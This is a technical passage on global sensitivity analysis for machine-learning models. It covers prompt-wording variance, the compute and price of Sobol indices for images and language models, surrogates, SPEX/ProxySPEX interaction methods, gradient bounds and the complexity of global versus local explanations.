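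### Variance caused by the wording of a prompt

Language models respond to changes that seem trivial to a person, such as a different layout or a spelling mistake. People word the same request in different ways, so varying the wording tests the model on realistic changes.

*Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance in a model's test results into three parts. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the question and p is its wording, then

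Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | d]) + E[Var(E[Y | d, p] | d)] + E[Var(Y | d, p)]

The variance in whether a model answers correctly comes from differences in difficulty between questions, the effect of wording, and variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly, and answers the other half correctly under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 75% and the total variance is 0.1875. A third of that variance comes from the questions and two thirds from the wording, a split that can't be calculated from the accuracy alone.

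The question part of the variance, divided by the total, is the first-order Sobol index for the question. The wording part includes every interaction between question and wording. Because each question has its own set of wordings, the method cannot distinguish a phrase that lowers performance on every question from one that lowers it only on certain questions. *Brittlebench* treats the wording part as an upper bound on the variance that wording alone causes.

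*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyses short word sequences in 132,000 prompt variations to look for phrases that affect the results. It finds that prompts with better average results are also more stable when their style changes. If the score has a maximum, this could be partly because prompts that average close to it have little room to vary.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured the interactions between parts of a prompt in 50 open models and found that small changes in wording often altered them severely, even when the output stayed the same. The running example can also give the same output for different reasons, and the difference is not visible in the output until something else changes. It returns 1 at (1, 0, 0), where there is no interaction, and at (−0.5, 1, 0.5), where the interaction contributes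 1.5 and x1 contributes −0.5.

Qin and colleagues found less of this instability in larger models, models with supervised fine-tuning and dense models (which use all their parameters for every word), and also when the prompt included worked examples. In each case, interactions that involved only a few parts of the prompt were more stable.

Gradients may help predict which prompts are fragile. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion to derive an upper bound on a model's sensitivity to rewording, and reports that the bound correlates strongly with an existing measure based on the model's actual outputs. The bound would therefore be useful for choosing which prompts to test. It doesn't establish how much a particular rewording will change the answer, because replacing a word is a jump in the input, and the gradients at the original word may not hold that far away.

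## What global analysis costs for large networks and many inputs

Gradients can suggest which prompts or pixels to test, but a variance-based analysis has to run the model on the altered inputs. It takes N(d + 2) runs for N rows of inputs and d features. The total compute therefore depends on the compute per run, the number of features, and how many rows it takes to get a stable answer. The analysis can also include millions of runs on inputs that the model would never receive in practice.

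### The price of the runs

For a photograph divided into 121 cells, Fel and colleagues used N = 32, which takes 3,936 forward passes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and giving each value its own mask would take 32 × 150,530 passes, or about 4.8 million. At the speed they measured in 2021 on a Tesla P100 graphics card, that would take about 2.2 hours per image. A current chip would probably need only minutes.

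Language models need far more computation per run. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and an analyst divides a 2,000-token prompt into 50 segments. With N = 1,000, the analysis takes 52,000 runs. A forward pass needs about two operations per active parameter per token, so reading the prompt takes 4×10^14 operations per run and about 2×10^19 for the whole analysis, not counting any text the model generates.

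The 52,000 prompts contain 104 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's most capable generally available model, so processing the prompts would cost $832. (Anthropic does not give the model's size, which may be very different from 100 billion parameters.) Anthropic's rate card for the earlier 5.1 models halves the price for batch processing. If the same discount applies, the cost falls to $416. Generating a 500-token answer to each prompt would add $1,040 at the standard price of $40 per million output tokens.

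Renting chips is cheaper for someone who has the model's weights. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that renters paid $2.74 an hour for Nvidia's H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the analysis takes about 14 chip-hours and costs about $40. The newer B200 is a little over twice as fast, but it cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the same analysis would cost about $60.

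The analyst can skip some of these runs. Each segment is either present or absent, so swapping in a value from the other table leaves the prompt unchanged about half the time, and the analyst can reuse the earlier output. But these prices are for explaining a single prompt. Repeating the full analysis for 1,000 prompts would cost $832,000 at Anthropic's standard price, or about $40,000 on rented H100s.

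### Sampling error

Adding features increases the number of runs but doesn't make any feature's score more accurate. In the analysis with 4.8 million runs, each pixel value's score is still based on only 32 comparisons.

In the running example, the standard error for the total index of x2 rises from about 0.04 with 1,000 random rows to about 0.24 with 32, so estimates of an index of 0.75 would typically fall between 0.5 and 1. Halving the error takes four times as many rows.

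Some models need far more rows than others. *Tree-based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis of environmental models* (Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel, 2018) gives the usual range as 100 to 10,000 or more, and cites a simulator with 30 inputs that needed over 130,000. By the N(d + 2) rule, that is about 4.2 million runs, nearly as many as for the image with 150,528 values. If each run took a minute, one computer would need about eight years.

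### The input distribution

Extra runs can't correct a badly chosen input distribution. They only reduce the standard error, which can make a wrong answer look trustworthy.

Masks are easy to sample but unrealistic. Realistic photographs are much harder to sample, and it is unclear what should count as a feature in them. The pixel in row 100 and column 50 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next, so its global score would mostly reflect where photographers tend to place their subjects. The seventeenth word of a prompt also changes its role from one prompt to the next. Features such as "brightness" or "politeness of the request" keep their meaning across inputs, but someone has to define them and find a way to vary them.

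As a shortcut, analysts often treat a fixed dataset as the input distribution. This preserves the correlations between features, but the dataset contains only recorded combinations, so it may provide no information about the large change they are worried about.

### Grouping, screening and better sampling

Grouping features is the simplest way to reduce the number of runs. Using 121 cells instead of 150,528 values cuts that number by a factor of about 1,200. The analyst then gets one score per group and can't tell which features in it matter. Grouping can also hide interactions. If x2 and x3 in the running example form one group, the group's first-order and total indices are both 0.75. The model then looks like a simple sum of x1 and the group, because the interaction between x2 and x3 is inside the group.

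Screening the features first also saves runs. With 1,000 features, ten Morris paths take 10,010 runs. If 20 features survive, Sobol indices with N = 1,000 take another 22,000. Computing them for all 1,000 features would take about a million runs. Screening can drop an important feature, or many features whose small effects add up. If each of the 980 discarded features has a first-order index of 0.0005, together they account for 49% of the variance.

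A third option is to choose the rows with a *quasi-random* sequence, which avoids the clumps and gaps that random points leave. For smooth functions that depend mainly on a few features, the error can then fall almost as fast as 1/N, instead of 1/√N. Fel and colleagues sampled their masks this way. With 49 cells, the ranking after 7,000 passes had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking after 10,000.

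Quasi-random sampling has only minor drawbacks. Its points aren't independent, so the usual standard error formula doesn't apply, and the analyst has to repeat the analysis with several randomised sequences to estimate the error. The benefit also shrinks if the output has jumps or hundreds of features matter.

### Surrogates and what simulator users do

People with slow simulators often analyse a surrogate model fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand simulator runs. The surrogate may take microseconds per run, so the sample size N can be as large as the analyst likes.

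Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel used ensembles of decision trees to score the inputs of a standard test function, a model of an H1N1 flu pandemic, and the CDICE model, which links the climate to the economy. They compared these scores with Sobol indices and Morris's method. The Extra-Trees algorithm, which randomises the points at which its trees split the data, did well against Morris's method and closely matched the relative sizes of the total Sobol indices.

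Trees also accept categorical inputs, such as a choice between two policies, and the modeller can fit them to runs already made for another purpose, whereas Morris's method needs specially arranged runs. But matching the relative sizes of the indices is a weaker result than matching the indices themselves. The modeller can use the relative sizes to decide which inputs to study first, but the share of the variance given for each input may still be wrong.

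The surrogate's own error limits what the modeller can conclude. Let R² be the share of the original model's variance that the surrogate explains on new inputs from the same distribution. If the surrogate ignores feature i, then

total index of feature i ≤ 1 − R²

The total index of feature i is the fraction of the output variance that the best possible predictor would leave unexplained if it did not use i. If a surrogate has an R² of 0.95, any feature it leaves out therefore has a total index of at most 0.05. With an R² of 0.6, an omitted feature could still account for up to 40% of the variance.

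That guarantee doesn't cover the features that the surrogate does use. Equally accurate surrogates can rely on different inputs, as the water-quality models did, so *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* recommends comparing the explanations from several surrogates and running more simulations where they disagree. When a simulator behaves randomly, common workflows also can't separate that randomness from the surrogate's error.

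Surrogates help most when each run of the model is slow and there are few features. They suit an image classifier poorly, because each pass takes only a millisecond or two and the surrogate would have to learn how the output depends on 150,528 values. A language model with a prompt split into 50 segments is a much better candidate.

### Methods that assume few interactions

An input with 50 segments has 2^50 possible masks, or about 10^15. SPEX, a method Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) developed for language models, relies on the assumption that only a few combinations of features matter. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" have to be read together.

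SPEX writes the model's output for a masked input as a sum of *Fourier coefficients*, one for each set T of features:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T)

Here S is the set of features left visible, and the sign depends on whether S and T share an even or odd number of features. If each feature is visible half the time, the coefficients also give the total indices. The index of feature i is the sum of F(T)² over the sets T that contain i, divided by the sum over all non-empty sets.

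For the running example at (1, 1, 1), with hidden features set to zero, only five of the eight coefficients are non-zero: 1.25 for the empty set, −0.5 for x1, −0.75 each for x2 and x3, and 0.75 for the pair x2 and x3. The total indices for x1, x2 and x3 are therefore 0.13, 0.58 and 0.58. If the function had 17 more features that it ignored, there would be over a million coefficients, but still only five would be non-zero.

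SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing every set:

1. Choose masks in a pattern that adds the coefficients together in a few hundred random groups. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one.
2. Shift the masks in a planned way. Each shift either flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which features it involves.
3. Read the sequence of signs as a coded message that identifies those features. The code can correct some errors, as in radio transmission.
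4. Subtract the coefficients found so far, which leaves more groups with a single large one, and repeat.

The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features if the number of important interactions stays the same. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 20,000 runs for 100 features. Going to 1,000 features would raise this by about half, while the number of runs needed for Sobol indices would grow almost tenfold.

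Their own method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It runs the language model on random masks, fits a surrogate made of decision trees, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. In their tests, this took between 2 and 8 times n·log2(n) masks for n features. For the 2,000-token prompt, counting every masked copy at its full length, the costs at $8 per million tokens compare as follows:

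| Analysis of one prompt | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol indices for every token, N = 1,000 | 2,002,000 | $32,032 |
| Sobol indices for 50 segments, N = 1,000 | 52,000 | $832 |
| ProxySPEX for 50 segments, largest setting | 2,258 | $36 |
| Sobol indices for 50 segments, N = 32 | 1,664 | $27 |
| Leaving out one segment at a time | 51 | $0.82 |

The saving depends on a second assumption, that important interactions among several features come with important interactions among fewer of those features. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, classifying film reviews and matching captions to images. They took the sets of features with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each set. Over 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

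Whether the assumption holds can depend on the baseline. If hidden features in the running example are set to −1 instead of 0, the coefficients for x2 and x3 alone disappear and only their interaction remains. The resulting function is hard to learn with decision trees, because splitting on x2 or x3 by itself doesn't improve the prediction. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method performs worse on such functions.

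In 2025 tests on four datasets, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better on average than a linear formula did. The test and training masks both hid features at random, so these results don't show how well the method predicts realistic edits. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. On one of them, they compared the interactions SPEX found with the passages people had marked as relevant. Those marks are only a list, so they can't confirm that the model combined the passages in the way SPEX reported.

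Both methods normally explain one input, but the output they analyse can also be an average over many inputs. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features, switched off random sets of them, and measured the model's accuracy on a set of history questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered much more in the later layers. Using these results to choose which heads to remove kept the model more accurate than using a linear formula.

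### One backward pass for all the slopes

Unlike most simulators, neural networks can compute slopes by backpropagation. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so averaging the squared slopes over N inputs takes about as much as 3N forward passes, whether there are ten features or 150,528.

In the timings by Fel and colleagues, a gradient took 0.031 seconds per image, so slopes for 1,000 photographs would take about 31 seconds. Sobol indices for all 150,528 values of one photograph, with N = 1,000, would take about 68 hours on the same card. The gradient method can also use real photographs, because it doesn't have to swap pixels between them.

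For the language model with 100 billion active parameters, computing slopes for 1,000 prompts would take about 1.2×10^18 operations, or less than $3 of H100 time. Sobol indices for just one prompt would take about 17 times as much computation. However, computing slopes requires access to the model's weights, and the slopes may not predict the effect of replacing a whole word.

Averaging slopes can still overestimate the importance of a feature that causes only small, rapid changes in the output, and can miss the effect of a sharp cut-off. The bound that averaged slopes give on total sensitivity indices assumes independent features, so it doesn't apply to real photographs, where neighbouring pixels are nearly always similar.

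Interactions also still take a lot of computation. An image with 150,528 values has about 11 billion pairs of values. A further backward pass gives one value's interactions with all the others, so a complete table would take about 150,000 passes for each image. Averaged slopes are therefore a good way to choose features for an analysis that takes more computation, as long as the analyst also tests a few features that scored low.

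### When global explanations are easier to compute than local ones

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that a global explanation is not always harder to compute than a local one, even though it has to cover every case. The paper studies *sufficient reasons*, which are sets of features that fix a yes-or-no decision whatever the values of the other features. A local sufficient reason does this for one case, and a global one does it for every possible case.

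They ask how hard it is to find the smallest such set. They count a problem as easy if an algorithm can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for *NP-hard* problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Problems complete for coNP are thought to be about as hard as NP-hard problems, and those complete for Σ2 are thought to be harder still.

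| Model | Smallest set for one case | Smallest set for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ2-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and networks, finding a smallest sufficient reason is easier globally than locally because there is only one minimal global reason. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 21 conditions. For an applicant who meets all 21, any 11 of them form a smallest sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 such reasons. The only global sufficient reason is the full set of 21, because each condition decides the outcome for some applicant.

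The global answer may be easier to find, but it's less useful because it includes every feature that could ever change a decision by itself, and for a realistic network that may be nearly all of them. Finding it still takes one call to a verification program for each feature, and any of those calls could take exponentially long.

Bassan, Amir and Katz also consider whether changing one feature alone can flip the decision, and here the global question is instead the harder one. With yes-or-no features, one extra forward pass answers the local question for a single case. Deciding whether the change can flip the decision in every possible case is coNP-complete for a network.

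*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the definition so that the decision only has to stay the same with a chosen probability. For local explanations, fixing another feature can then make the decision less likely to stay the same. In the running example, suppose the lender approves scores above zero and an applicant is at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If only x1 stays fixed and the others vary, the lender approves 73% of the time. Fixing x2 as well lowers this to 67%, because x2 can no longer be close to zero, where approval is certain. A search that removes one feature at a time can therefore stop too early and miss a smaller set.

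Averaged over all cases, fixing another feature never lowers the probability, so a simple search works. It starts with every feature and drops each one in turn if the rest still meet the target probability. With a fixed dataset as the input distribution, this takes polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, while the local version remains NP-hard. No smaller subset of the features the search returns meets the target, though a smaller set may exist elsewhere. An algorithm can provably get within a constant factor of the smallest set's size in the global version, but no such guarantee is possible in the local one.

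Using a dataset makes the problem easy partly because the search needs only the model's decisions on the recorded cases and never tests a new combination of features. The search can also return a reason that says nothing about how the model works. If every applicant in the data has a different income, fixing the income leaves only one possible record, so income alone counts as a sufficient reason even if the model ignores it. Grouping incomes into bands would avoid this.

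*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that computing Shapley values exactly is also hard for several kinds of network, even with a single fixed baseline. For linear regression and for tree ensembles that predict a number, both local and global values take polynomial time with marginal filling. However, the paper defines the global value as the average of the signed local scores, so the polynomial-time result doesn't cover the average absolute scores that practitioners usually report. In the running example, the signed averages are zero for all three features because positive and negative scores cancel.

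These theorems all concern exact answers in the worst case, and an estimate can take much less computation. Counting exactly how many combinations of the other features leave a network's decision unchanged is at least as hard as any NP problem. But testing 1,000 random combinations gives an estimate of the fraction that leave it unchanged, and that estimate is within about three percentage points 95% of the time, however many features there are. Sampling helps much less with choosing which features to hold fixed, because the number of possible sets doubles with every feature added.
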